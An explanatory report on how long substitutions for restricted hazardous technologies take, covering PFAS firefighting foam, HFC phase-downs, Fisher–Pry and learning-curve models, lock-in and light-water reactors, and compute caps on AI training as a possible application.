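# How long it takes to replace a restricted technology with a safer but initially weaker substitute

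## What is being timed

When a government restricts an established but hazardous technology (the *incumbent*), a safer one (the *substitute*) usually has to take over its work. The substitute is often more expensive or less capable at first. Replacing the incumbent can take from a few years to several decades, depending on the case and on how one measures the time.

The American military is still replacing the firefighting foam on its bases. The foam, used on jet-fuel fires, contains PFAS, a class of chemicals that may cause cancer and liver damage and that has turned up in drinking water near bases. In its defense law for fiscal year 2020, Congress told the military to stop using the foam at its installations after October 1, 2024, with waivers possible until October 2026 and an exemption for ships. *Firefighting Foam* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, explains that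 some firefighting systems need a foam that can withstand certain temperatures or be mixed with water in advance, and that the fluorine-free foams do not meet either requirement. The transition covers about 1,500 facilities and more than 6,800 vehicles and other mobile units, at an estimated cost of over $2.1 billion. The military found an acceptable foam only in September 2023, after nearly a decade of research, according to Military.com's *Pentagon Likely to Continue Using PFAS-Based Firefighting Foam for 2 More Years* (2024).

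The Pentagon then waived the ban through October 2026. The negotiated text of the next defense bill delayed the end of use by two more years (Frazin 2025, *Defense Bill Delays Phaseout Of ‘Forever Chemicals’ In Firefighting Foam*), and the president signed that bill on December 18, 2025 (Wilson 2025, *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). By July 2026 the military had begun to switch, but it still had millions of gallons of old foam and rinse water to remove (Reese 2026, *AFFF management enters new era after incineration pause lifted*).

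Several terms used in other cases apply here. A foam that worked in the existing tanks and pipes without changes would have been a *drop-in substitute*. The tanks, pipes and trucks built around the old foam are its *installed base*. *Qualification* is the testing and official approval a substitute needs before anyone may use it. Ships' permission to keep using the old foam is an *exemption*. Congress set its deadline years before the military had an acceptable foam, which makes the law a *technology-forcing rule*, a rule whose target no available technology can yet meet at acceptable cost.

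### Start dates and end dates

How long the switch to a new foam takes depends on which start and end dates are used. The military found an acceptable foam nearly ten years after research began and about four years after the law. The last use of the old foam on land may come eight years or more after the law, and the last use at sea has no date.

Energy historians disagree about how to time a transition. Sovacool (2016), in *The history and politics of energy transitions*, set ten fast transitions against the usual view that such changes take many decades, and concluded that much of the disagreement comes from "what or when one counts". Brazil's shift to cars that run on any mix of petrol and ethanol took one year from the start of the national programme, more than twenty from the invention of such a car in 1980, almost thirty from the start of the country's ethanol policy, and over eighty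 from the first Brazilian engine that could burn ethanol. Air conditioning reached a quarter of American homes in 1963, 16 years after the first cheap window unit and 61 years after Willis Carrier's first modern system.

The replacement of a restricted technology has at least four defensible start dates: when people learned of the harm, when someone invented the substitute, when the government announced the rule, and when the rule became binding. The end date can be when the substitute becomes as good as the restricted technology, when it has half or nine-tenths of the market, or when the last exempted user stops using the restricted technology.

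*Parity time* is the time until the substitute does the job as well as the incumbent at the same cost. It measures technical and economic progress, and it means little without a stated start date.

*Takeover time* is the time the substitute's share of use takes to rise from 10% to 90%. Shares tend to follow an S-shaped curve, slow at both ends and fast in the middle. The standard formula is the logistic function, s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where s is the share at time t, t₀ is the time when the share passes 50%, and k sets the curve's steepness. Rising from 10% to 90% then takes ln(81)/k, or about 4.4/k, and rising from 1% to 99% takes slightly more than twice as long. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016) use this measure in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*. They object that Sovacool measured only up to a 25% share, while older studies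 measured up to 50%, and they would double his figures to make them comparable. Their objection to mixing end points holds, but doubling looks too harsh, since on their own curve going from 1% to 50% takes only about 1.3 times as long as going from 1% to 25%.

*Time to last use* runs from the first binding restriction to the end of the last exempted use. It is usually the figure that matters most to people who live near the hazard.

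An invented case shows how far apart the three can lie. The product is a cleaning solvent.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1960 | Doctors establish that the solvent damages nerves |
| 1970 | A chemist demonstrates a safer solvent that costs more and cleans less well |
| 1975 | The government announces a schedule of cuts |
| 1980 | The first cut takes effect |
| 1981 | The safer solvent reaches 10% of use |
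| 1985 | It reaches 50% |
| 1989 | It reaches 90% |
| 1990 | It cleans as well as the old solvent, at the same price |
| 2020 | The last exemption, for aircraft parts, ends |

The takeover time is 8 years. The parity time is 20 years from the invention, or 10 from the first cut. The time to last use is 40 years, or 60 if counted from the discovery of the harm. All of these figures are correct. In this story the substitute reaches 90% of the market a year before it reaches parity, because the rule pushes users onto it while it is still the worse product. The curve that fits the 8-year takeover would put the safer solvent at 99% by about 1993, but some use of the old one continues for another 27 years. A fast takeover is therefore a poor guide to when the incumbent will be gone.

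The measured time also depends on whether "share" means share of new sales or share of equipment in use, because a substitute's share of sales can rise much faster. Grubler and colleagues give the example of catalytic converters, which clean car exhaust. After American regulators required them, every new car had one in less than a year, but it took 10 years for 80% of the cars on the road to have one and 20 years to reach 98%. Brazil's flexible-fuel cars made up 90% of new sales in 2009 but only about 40% of registered cars in 2010. When the harm comes from use, the share of equipment in use matters more, and sales figures alone will make the replacement look faster than it was.

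### What the rule limits

Restrictions can apply to different things, such as production or use, and this affects what period is being timed and whether it ever ends. *Frequent Questions on the Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes how American rules combine several kinds of restriction on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that can warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same amount of carbon dioxide. Companies need allowances to make or import HFCs in bulk, under a quota that falls from 90% of a historical baseline in 2022 to 60% in 2024, 30% in 2029, 20% in 2034 and 15% from 2036. Separate bans on particular uses began in January 2025 to bar the most warming HFCs from new foams, aerosols and cooling equipment. In 2026, EPA's rule on the *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* revised some of these bans. Owners may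 run existing equipment until it wears out.

A quota makes the incumbent scarcer for everyone, and buyers decide which uses end first. When a regulator bans specific uses instead, it makes that choice and can start with the uses that already have a good substitute. Scheduled cuts are called a *phase-out* if they end at zero and a *phase-down* if they end above zero, as with HFCs. A phase-down may have no time to last use, because the rule never requires use to end.

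A government can also limit an input that makers need to produce the thing it worries about. The HFC quota works partly this way and has a gap typical of such limits. It covers gas in bulk but not gas already sealed inside an imported air conditioner, so EPA needed a separate rule for products. Limiting an input also allows and encourages makers to produce the same product with less of it.

### Dearer, worse or unproven

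A substitute can be "not as good yet" in three ways. A more expensive substitute does the whole job, and users could switch tomorrow if someone paid for it. Its price often falls as production grows. A substitute that performs worse leaves part of the job undone, as with a foam that fails at some temperatures. A subsidy does not help with that until engineers solve the problem. An unproven substitute may already be good and cheap, but nobody has tested it enough to rely on it, so the wait is mostly for qualification.

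European chemicals law turns these distinctions into a test. A company that asks to keep using a listed hazardous substance on the grounds that the benefits to society outweigh the risk must also show that no suitable alternative exists. The European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020), which follows a 2019 court judgment on lead-based pigments, says a suitable alternative must be safer, technically and economically feasible in the EU, and available from producers in practice and within the law. One that is "still under research and development, although in an advanced phase" does not count. If a suitable alternative exists in general but the applicant cannot yet use it, the company may still get permission, provided it files a substitution plan with dated steps.

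Timing a handover takes a number as well as that yes-or-no test. This report uses the *performance gap*, which is how much worse or costlier the substitute is than the incumbent at a given date, stated as a factor where possible. A substitute that costs three times as much has a gap of three. The date matters because the incumbent may be improving too.

A technology can be slow to replace even when its substitute is only slightly weaker. One reason is *lock-in*, in which a technology persists because past adoption has made it cheaper, better understood or better supported than its rivals. As an example, Grubler and colleagues cite England, which pioneered coal and gave it up later and more slowly than southern European countries that had never relied on it so heavily.

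Whether a substitute counts as safer can also change over time. Manufacturers developed HFCs, which spare the ozone layer, to replace chemicals that destroy it. Governments later restricted HFCs too, because they warm the climate. Replacing a restricted technology with one that also turns out to be harmful is called *regrettable substitution*. In such cases, the first replacement can be recorded as complete even though a second is needed and has not begun.

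### Training compute and the case of AI

Developers train a modern AI model by having computer chips repeatedly adjust billions of numbers inside a network until its outputs fit a very large body of data. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). This unit is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. A law-journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP per second the car's speed.

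A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 10,000 such chips running without pause would need about four months. Most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations, according to its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

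A *compute cap* is a legal upper limit on training compute. It is stricter than the compute thresholds in government rules so far, which trigger duties such as reporting and testing but do not forbid training. How strict a cap of a given size is also depends on what counts toward it. Estimates usually cover only the final run of the main training stage, as the law-journal article explains, while the EU's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

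Compute attracts regulators because data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and therefore hard to control. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list four properties that make them easier to govern: large clusters are hard to hide, owners can exclude others from using them, their output is measurable, and very few firms can make the chips. As an alternative to a cap, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable.

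A cap would limit an input to today's large general-purpose models, and some proposals rest on the hope that safer designs would take their place. In that reading, the large models are the incumbent. The substitute could be a narrower system built for one field (such as protein chemistry), a more interpretable one whose workings people can inspect and follow, or a non-agentic one that answers questions but does not pursue goals or take actions by itself.

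Parity means something different for each kind of substitute. A narrow system has to match the large model only in its own field, and Sastry and colleagues note that some specialised systems have done impressive work with far less compute. An interpretable system might have to match the large model everywhere. A non-agentic system will never do an agent's work unaided, so someone has to decide which tasks count before anyone can measure the time to parity. The three kinds of shortfall also apply here. A safer design could need ten times the compute for the same result, fail at some tasks altogether, or never have had a large-scale trial. In the first case, a cap set in FLOP would restrict the substitute as well as the incumbent.

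Two other quantities complicate timing under a cap. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability developers get from a given amount of training compute. Older estimates in the law-journal article put its growth at the equivalent of doubling the compute budget every nine months, so the incumbent could keep improving under a fixed cap. *Overhang* is the unused potential, such as better hardware, that builds up during a restriction and could allow a jump in capability when the restriction ends. The research group Epoch AI reported in its *Data Insights* in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued through a three-year cap, chip sales would be adding computing power about fifteen times as fast at the end of the cap as at the start.

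## Economic models of substitution

The S-shaped curve behind the definition of takeover time goes back to a model that Fisher and Pry published in 1971. Dattee, FitzPatrick and Weil, in *The dynamics of technological substitutions*, list its three assumptions. Many technical advances consist of one way of meeting a need displacing another. The new way often displaces the old one completely. And the proportional growth of the new way's share depends on how much of the old way is left to displace. If f is the substitute's share of use, this gives

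df/dt = b·f·(1 − f), and therefore f/(1 − f) = exp(b(t − t₀)).

This is the logistic curve from the previous section, with b in place of k. As before, t₀ is the date when the substitute reaches a 50% share. The ratio of the substitute's use to the incumbent's, f/(1 − f), grows at the constant rate b. A takeover lasts about 4.4/b, or 20 years if b is 0.22 a year.

The formula fits many past cases well. *Patterns of Change* (Nakicenovic, 1985) reports about 300 successful applications of a version that allows more than two competitors. The Bessemer process, for example, took almost 90% of American steelmaking from older methods within about two decades. The formula is less reliable for forecasting. Some energy sources strayed from their fitted curves for more than twenty years, and Nakicenovic projected that oil would fall to about 30% of American energy by the end of the century, behind natural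 gas. In 2000 oil still supplied well over a third and gas about a quarter.

The formula also gives no start date. Forecasters estimate t₀ from the data once a substitution is under way, and Fisher and Pry claimed only that a substitution will run to completion once it has reached a few percent. In their equation, a substitute with no share never gains any, because its growth is proportional to its share. A substitute with a 0.1% share needs about 21 years to reach 10% when b is 0.22, slightly longer than the takeover. At 0.1%, the loss of one large customer could end its use. Collections of S-curves rarely include substitutes that failed at 1%, so the good fit of past curves is weak evidence about a substitute that has barely started.

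Fisher and Pry assumed that the substitution rate, b, is constant, but a restriction can change it. A ban on new sales can raise b suddenly, and exemptions can lower it again near the end. To predict b, or when substitution will start, we need to know why buyers switch. Lyneis (1993), in *A Dynamic Model of Technology Diffusion*, points to price, performance and marketing, all of which change as a product spreads.

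### Learning curves

A learning curve relates unit cost to cumulative output, the number of units producers have ever made. In its usual form, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles.

Take a substitute that costs twice as much as the incumbent and gets 20% cheaper with each doubling. It reaches the incumbent's cost after n doublings, where 0.8ⁿ = 0.5, which makes n about 3.1. Cumulative output has to grow about 8.6-fold. If it grows 30% a year, that takes about 8 years, and if it doubles every year, about 3. (The incumbent's own cost stays still in this example.)

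Suppose producers have made 1,000 units of the substitute and must make about 7,600 more to reach parity. If cumulative output grows 30% a year, they would sell only 300 units in the first year and reach parity in about eight years. If a rule reserves a fifth of a 10,000-unit annual market for the substitute, sales rise to 2,000 a year and parity takes just under four years. Without the rule, each buyer would do better to wait while others paid for the early, expensive units.

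The rule does not make the learning cheaper. Buyers pay a total premium equal to the price of about 2,100 units of the incumbent before the substitute reaches parity, whether that takes four years or eight. But if the rule gave the substitute the entire market at once, the same calculation would put parity at nine months, which is not credible because engineers need time to turn experience into better designs and factories. Guaranteed sales also help only with shortcomings that production experience can fix.

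Robinson (1980), in *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution, and Technological Change*, put learning curves into a simulation of two competing products. She found that the course of a substitution depends heavily on how the two curves compare in where they start, how steeply they fall and where they level off. A high starting cost can prevent the substitution altogether. A substitute that starts at ten times the incumbent's cost loses money on its sales, attracts little investment and so never moves down its curve. She compares this barrier to the activation energy needed to start a chemical reaction. Some substitutes overcome it in a niche where buyers will pay more, as plastics did by replacing whalebone and tortoiseshell before they replaced glass and metal. A government can also create such a niche by guaranteeing a market.

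The level at which costs stop falling matters more in the long run. In Robinson's example, mechanical fruit picking probably ends up costing about as much as picking by hand, so it has spread slowly and only where wages are high. A safer substitute whose cost levels off 20% above the incumbent's never reaches cost parity, so buyers would go back to the incumbent unless the restriction were permanent.

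Robinson also modelled learning that makes a product more attractive to buyers, through better design, supporting infrastructure or familiarity. In her simulations, this tended to have a stronger effect than learning to produce more cheaply, because it raises demand and prices, and therefore profits and investment, whereas cheaper production tends to lower prices.

I would also be careful with learning rates fitted to past data.

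Higher sales and lower costs each cause the other, and laboratory research can also cut costs without any sales. If research caused much of a past cost decline, guaranteeing demand will lower costs less than a curve fitted to that decline predicts.

### Where researchers choose to work

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, built a model in which research does most of the work. An economy makes its output from two inputs, one clean and one dirty, such as electricity from wind and from coal. Scientists choose each period which of the two technologies to improve, and they go where they expect more profit. The ratio of expected profits from clean and dirty research is

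Π_c/Π_d = (η_c/η_d) × (p_c/p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c/L_d) × (A_c/A_d).

Here η is the chance that a research project succeeds, p is the price of the input, L is the number of workers who produce it (a measure of market size), and A is the productivity of its technology. The constant α is one third in the paper's numerical example.

The productivity effect favours the more advanced technology, because each advance multiplies the quality that earlier researchers achieved. The price effect favours the less advanced one, because its output is scarcer and therefore more expensive. The market-size effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily users switch. At ε = 3, a 1% rise in the relative price of one input cuts its relative use by about 3%. When ε is above 1, the more advanced technology also has the larger market, and the productivity and market-size effects together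 outweigh the price effect. If ε = 3 and the clean technology is half as productive as the dirty one, clean research earns only about 40% as much as dirty research. All researchers then work on the dirty technology, and the gap grows.

A subsidy large enough to offset that handicap moves the scientists to clean research. The clean technology then improves while the dirty one does not, and once the two are roughly level, scientists stay with the clean one without further subsidy. A temporary intervention can therefore have a permanent effect, though it may be needed for a long time. In the numerical example, research raises productivity by 2% a year, so a technology that starts half as productive needs about 35 years to catch up.

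Temporary regulation is enough only if the two inputs are close substitutes, which means an elasticity of substitution (ε) of at least 1.5 when α is one third. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, progress in the clean technology also raises demand for the dirty input by making the whole economy richer, so the government has to keep regulating. If ε is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the only way to avoid environmental disaster in the model is to stop growth.

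Delaying the switch postpones parity by more than the delay itself, because the dirty technology keeps improving in the meantime. If whichever technology researchers work on improves by 2% a year, waiting ten years widens the gap by about 22%, which takes another ten years to close, so parity arrives twenty years later. The paper also gives a formula for the period of slow growth, defined as the time the economy needs after the switch to reach the output it would otherwise have reached in one five-year period. With ε = 3, this is three periods if the dirty technology is twice as productive and five if it is four times as productive.

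Acemoglu and colleagues recommend combining a tax on the dirty input with a subsidy for clean research. In one of their settings, a government that used only the tax would have to set it 40 times higher at the start than if it used both. A restriction on use resembles the tax because it steers research by shrinking the incumbent's market and leaves users worse off while they wait for the substitute to improve. This suggests that governments should pay for research on the substitute as well as restricting the incumbent. In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2009) also found that regulation in rich countries alone may prevent disaster if the inputs are close enough substitutes.

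Some evidence supports the basic mechanism. The 2012 paper cites David Popp's study of American patents from 1970 to 1994, which found that energy prices affected how many energy-saving inventions people patented. Patents filed after the ozone treaty make it possible to test whether a restriction has a similar effect. The model also assumes, more doubtfully, that advances in the dirty technology do nothing for the clean one. If much of what researchers learn about the dirty technology also applies to the clean one, delay does less harm than the model implies.

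### Lock-in

In the models so far, the substitute's initial disadvantage is assumed rather than explained. Arthur's work on lock-in explains how a technology can gain and keep a lead partly by chance. He set out the argument in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) and published the best-known version in 1989.

In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Users arrive in random order, and each picks whichever technology is better for them at that moment. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but both technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them. With Arthur's numbers, as given by Puffert in *Path Dependence*, the first users who prefer A get a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, the others get the reverse, and every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff for everyone. Once A leads by more than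 20 adoptions, even the people who prefer B do better with A, and nobody chooses B again. Because users arrive at random, the lead wanders as in a series of coin tosses, and one side gets 20 ahead after about 400 adoptions on average.

Neither technology is better for everyone in this first example, but in Arthur's second example one of them eventually would be. A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 for every ten adoptions, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. B would be better for everyone after 30 adoptions, but nobody adopts it because A offers each user in turn a higher payoff.

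In the second example, a government that restricts A before anyone has adopted it must bring about slightly more than 20 adoptions of B, after which users choose B by themselves. If A already has 90 adoptions, the government must bring about more than 50 adoptions of B. Smaller measures have no effect. With A at 90 adoptions and B at none, for example, A's payoff is 15 higher, so a subsidy of 5 for B changes nobody's choice. Arthur concluded that ordinary marginal incentives may fail once a technology has locked in.

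Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people can foresee such outcomes. According to Puffert, they argued that the owner of B could sell below cost to early users and recover the money later, so an inferior technology should survive only where switching would cost more than it is worth. Puffert replies that foresight is usually poor in the disputed cases, where people adopt A because they do not yet know that B would become better.

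Third parties receive most of the benefit of added safety, so the owner of a safer technology cannot charge buyers for that benefit and has less reason to pay for early losses.

How long lock-in lasts depends on its cause. Durable equipment delays a switch only until the equipment wears out, but the need for parts to fit together can delay a switch indefinitely. Puffert's example is the standard railway gauge, which George Stephenson carried over from horse-drawn coal trams. None of the original track or rolling stock is still in use, but each replacement had to fit what was already there.

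### The case of the light-water reactor

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) is the best-known application of Arthur's theory to a hazardous technology. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary ("light") water to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Others use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or use gas as the coolant. Cowan argued that engineers considered light water inferior to some of its rivals, and that it became dominant because the US Navy adopted it early for submarines and developed it heavily. By the time other designs were ready for the civilian market, light water was too far ahead for them to catch up.

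Several later writers accept this account. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors initially seemed likely to dominate civilian nuclear power, and the eventual choice of light water had little to do with the technology itself. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) argues that light water blocked alternatives that were both safer and cheaper. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* attributes engineers' failure to develop a safer reactor, even after severe accidents, to the same history.

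The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) gives a different explanation. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, built experimental and demonstration reactors of several kinds, and the light-water ones proved the most economical and reliable. The commission concentrated on light water only after the alternatives had failed in a second round of demonstration plants. American utilities then bought all their commercial plants in the twelve years from 1963 to 1975.

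These accounts are more compatible than they appear. Light water may well have been the best reactor available in 1963, partly because the Navy had already paid for its early development. In Arthur's second example, too, A is the better choice for each early user. The demonstration plants compared designs at different stages of development, so their results don't show which would have been better after equal investment. Experience in Europe gives Cowan's critics some support. Britain and France started with gas-cooled reactors, backed by domestic industries, yet France changed to light water around 1970 and Britain chose it for Sizewell B, which opened in 1995. But when they made these choices, both countries could draw on decades of American experience with light water, so Cowan's theory would also predict them.

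The claim that the losing designs were safer is harder to support. Few of them ran for long at commercial scale, and many comparisons set a proposed reactor against one with a long record of known faults. For example, the National Academies committee that assessed advanced reactors in *Nuclear Power* (1992) worked from design concepts that vendors had presented. Cowan's study is good evidence that an early lead can decide which technology wins, but much weaker evidence that a safer and cheaper reactor was available.

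### Incumbents that improve

The learning-curve example held the incumbent's cost fixed, but a firm whose product is under threat may work harder to improve it. Management researchers call this the sailing ship effect, after the story that sailing ships improved fastest once steamships began to compete with them. Dattee and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation in which buyers compare the price and performance of successive technologies. Rapid late improvement in the old technology delayed the new one's takeover.

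Even modest improvement in the incumbent can delay cost parity by years. In the earlier example, the substitute's output grows 30% a year and its cost falls about 8% a year. If the incumbent's cost falls 3% a year, parity takes about 13 years instead of 8. If the incumbent's cost also falls 8% a year, the substitute never catches up.

Acemoglu and colleagues' model gives the opposite result, because research on the incumbent stops as soon as scientists find the substitute more profitable. Which happens probably depends on the rule. A company that expects to lose its whole market in five years has little time to earn back an investment in the old product, unless a better version might win it an exemption. A company facing a limit on emissions or on an input can stay in business by improving that product. A simulation shows only that a defensive surge could cause a delay, not how often one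 does.

### Slowing a risky technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a different situation, with generative AI in mind. The old technology is safe, the new one is more productive but possibly dangerous, and the government decides how fast each sector of the economy should adopt it. A disaster may reveal that the new technology does great harm, and some of the sectors using it will then be unable to go back to the old one. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely.

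In one numerical example, the technology initially has a 20% probability of proving disastrous, and if it is disastrous, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster lowers the odds by about 5%, so the probability falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. A sector should adopt the new technology when the extra output outweighs the expected harm, so the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage adopt first, and adoption speeds up later.

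In the example, the old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new one grows by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years; at 3.8%, it takes almost 60. The faster-growing technology gets its first users after about 9 years instead of 18, by the paper's formula, but the most vulnerable sectors wait longer. They wait longer because the harm from a disaster grows in step with the technology's productivity. Fast growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters relatively little.

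The first reason depends on harm and productivity rising together. If better versions of a technology were also easier to control, the case for waiting longer would weaken. Another assumption is that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people discover harms mainly by using the technology, a strict limit would slow the learning that is supposed to justify lifting it. Acemoglu and Lensman leave that case to future work.

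In this model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the harm. One remedy is a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk sectors may use the technology freely and high-risk sectors must wait until a set date. This is closer to a ban on specific uses than to a general quota. Unlike in the learning-curve model, protection does not help the safer technology, which grows at 2% regardless. The length of the restriction depends on how quickly fear of a disaster fades.

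### The missing numbers

All these models calculate durations from assumed rates, and small differences in the rates change the durations greatly. For a substitute that starts at twice the incumbent's cost, the number of years to parity varies as follows.

| Fall in cost per doubling | Cumulative output grows 10% a year | Grows 30% a year | Doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | 17 | 7 |
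| 20% | 23 | 8 | 3 |
| 30% | 14 | 5 | 2 |

A restriction can move a substitute from one column to another, but it has much less influence over the row. The row depends on the technology, and nobody knows it for certain until producers have doubled their cumulative output several times.

The elasticity of substitution has a similar effect in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. When it is 10, the clean input supplies 90% of the total after 30 years. When it is 3, reaching that share takes more than 100 years, even if all research switches to clean technology immediately. They chose these values to show the contrast, without trying to estimate the true one. Acemoglu and Lensman describe the uncertainty about their own parameters as huge. For a substitute with hardly any sales, the best available guide to these parameters is how long earlier replacements took.

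## Samples of many past substitutions

Fisher and Pry fitted their curve to 17 substitutions, most of them between industrial materials or processes. Peterka and Fleck (1978) reprint the results in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*. The takeover times average about 33 years, with a median of 26. Synthetic detergents were the fastest, replacing soap in just over 8 years in Japan and just under 9 in the United States. Synthetic rubber and synthetic fibres were the slowest, at 58 years each.

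Many of these figures are partly forecasts. Adding half the takeover time to the midpoint date gives the year when a substitute should reach 90%. For 10 of the 17 cases, that year falls after 1971, when Fisher and Pry published, and for synthetic fibres it is 1998. The seven finished takeovers average 24 years, and the ten unfinished ones average 39. Slow substitutions are more likely to be unfinished at any given date, so a sample of only finished cases will make substitution look faster than it is.

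Two of the 17 substitutions replaced hazardous products. Titanium dioxide took 26 years to replace lead and zinc pigments in paint. Organic insecticides took 19 years to replace inorganic ones, but they included DDT, which many governments later banned, so this substitution partly replaced one hazard with another.

Grübler, who also led the 2016 reply to Sovacool, compiled much larger samples in *Time for a Change* (1996). He started with 117 American cases that he and his colleagues had studied, then added others from the literature to make 265. The average time from 10% to 90% was 57.5 years in the first sample and 41 in the expanded one, with standard deviations of 52.5 and 42. Durations ranged from a few years to about three centuries, most commonly 15 to 30 years.

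A few very slow processes raise these averages. The American workforce, for example, took about 200 years to move from farming to manufacturing to services, and the samples also include the spread of literacy and the fall in infant mortality. For one product replacing another, 15 to 30 years is a better first guess than 41 or 57.5 years.

All these figures leave out the years before a substitute reaches 10%. Grubler and colleagues cite a study of 16 energy technologies, which took an average of 22 years to go from first commercial sales to adoption by 2.5% of potential users. A substitute with Fisher and Pry's median takeover time would then need about 35 more years to go from 2.5% to 90%, for a total of about 57 years. This total is rough because it combines two samples, but it is more than twice the median takeover time.

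### The 2016 dispute

*How long will it take?* (Sovacool, 2016) opened the dispute over how fast energy transitions can happen. These are its ten fast cases, with the number of years each took to go from 1% to 25% of its market.

| Case | Years | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible-fuel cars, Brazil | 1 | Tax breaks; counts new sales only |
| Oil, Kuwait | 2 | Giant oilfield, very small population |
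| Gas stoves, Indonesia | 3 | Government gave away stoves and the first gas cylinder |
| Combined heat and power, Denmark | 3 | Many heating networks already in place |
| Efficient lighting equipment, Sweden | 7 | Cut electricity use by 30–70% |
| Improved cookstoves, China | 8 | National programme |
| Natural gas, Netherlands | 10 | Giant gas field |
| Nuclear power, France | 11 | One state-owned utility, standard designs |
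| End of coal power, Ontario | 11 | Fall from 25% to zero |
| Air conditioning, United States | 16 | Cheap window units |

Grubler and colleagues countered with transitions in western European economies that took 47 to 69 years. To make Sovacool's cases comparable, they dropped Brazil and Kuwait and doubled the durations of the rest, which gave 6 to 32 years. Their own curve implies a smaller correction, a factor of about 1.3, which would give 4 to 21 years. The fast cases are still faster under either correction, so the choice of end point explains only part of the disagreement. The rest arises because most of the fast cases put a proven technology into a single country, while the slow ones changed a whole economy's energy supply.

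By 1982, nuclear reactors supplied almost 40% of France's electricity. This was eight years after Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a large reactor programme in 1974, and 34 years after the country's first research reactor in 1948. France was building light-water reactors, which American engineers had spent two decades developing, so the eight years measure how fast a centralised state could deploy a design that already worked. A government that restricts an incumbent technology while engineers are still developing the substitute should expect the replacement to take closer to 34 years.

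Sovacool and Geels (2016), in *Further reflections on the temporality of energy transitions*, answered that different parts of an energy system change at different speeds, as do systems of different sizes. Grubler and colleagues credited Sovacool with moving the discussion from how long a transition takes to what it takes to make one fast. By 2025 that had become the main question. In *The acceleration of low-carbon transitions*, Sovacool, Geels and colleagues (2025) observe that several such transitions are speeding up and ask what drives them.

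### What predicts speed

The need for new infrastructure matters a great deal. Grubler and colleagues compare American and Soviet transport, using the same 10%-to-90% measure.

| Change | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing steam locomotives on existing track | 12 years | 13 years |
| Upgrading existing track | 26 | 27 |
| Building the railway network | 54 | 37 and 44 (two waves) |
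| Building all transport networks | 80 | 80 |

The two countries had opposite economic systems, but their times are similar except for the railway network. At least in transport, a government's power to give orders seems to have mattered less than how much had to be built.

The lifetime of equipment also limits how fast a substitute can spread. Cars replaced horses on American roads with a takeover time of 12 years, and catalytic converters also took 12 years to spread through the American car fleet. Grübler attributes this to the working lives of horses and cars, which are both about ten to twelve years. People wanted cars, whereas regulators imposed converters, which do nothing for the driver, so a rule can apparently make a product with no private benefit spread as fast as a popular one. But a car with a converter still does everything a car did before, so this case doesn't show what happens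 when the substitute does the job worse. Grübler and colleagues cite Everett Rogers, who wrote the standard survey of diffusion research and warned that an order from above does not necessarily speed adoption if users think the new product is worse.

The advantage to the user is the best-measured predictor of how fast an innovation replaces an older technology. Edwin Mansfield studied 12 industrial innovations and Stephen Davies studied 22. Their takeover times ran from 2 years, for tin cans in American brewing, to 52 years, for an innovation in British weaving. According to Grubler and colleagues, the size of the investment, its expected profitability and the industry concerned explained most of the variation. In Mansfield's sample, an innovation that cost twice as much to install had to be 2.3 times as profitable to spread at the same speed. A substitute that starts out worse and more expensive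 is at a disadvantage on both profitability and investment size until a tax, a subsidy or a ban changes the buyer's calculation.

Grubler and colleagues report that, across 13 energy technologies, small markets change faster than large ones, and countries that adopt a technology late do so faster than the pioneers. Late adopters move faster because they get a better and cheaper product. The first country to restrict a technology will therefore probably wait longer for a substitute than those that follow.

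### Deliberate phase-outs

Most of these substitutions were voluntary, unlike the replacement of a restricted technology. Peterka, who tried to explain Fisher and Pry's results, described technical progress as the replacement of existing ways of meeting needs by "new and superior ones". Brewers chose tin cans because they expected to make money from them. The closest case to a forced switch among the 17 is synthetic rubber during the Second World War, when a large effort went into supporting the substitute. The wartime figures are the main outliers from the fitted curve, but the substitution as a whole was still one of the two slowest.

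The samples also leave out failures. Rogers called this the pro-innovation bias of diffusion research. Grubler and colleagues give household fuel as an example. Indonesia's quick change to gas stoves appears in Sovacool's list, but many programmes in India had produced no comparable change.

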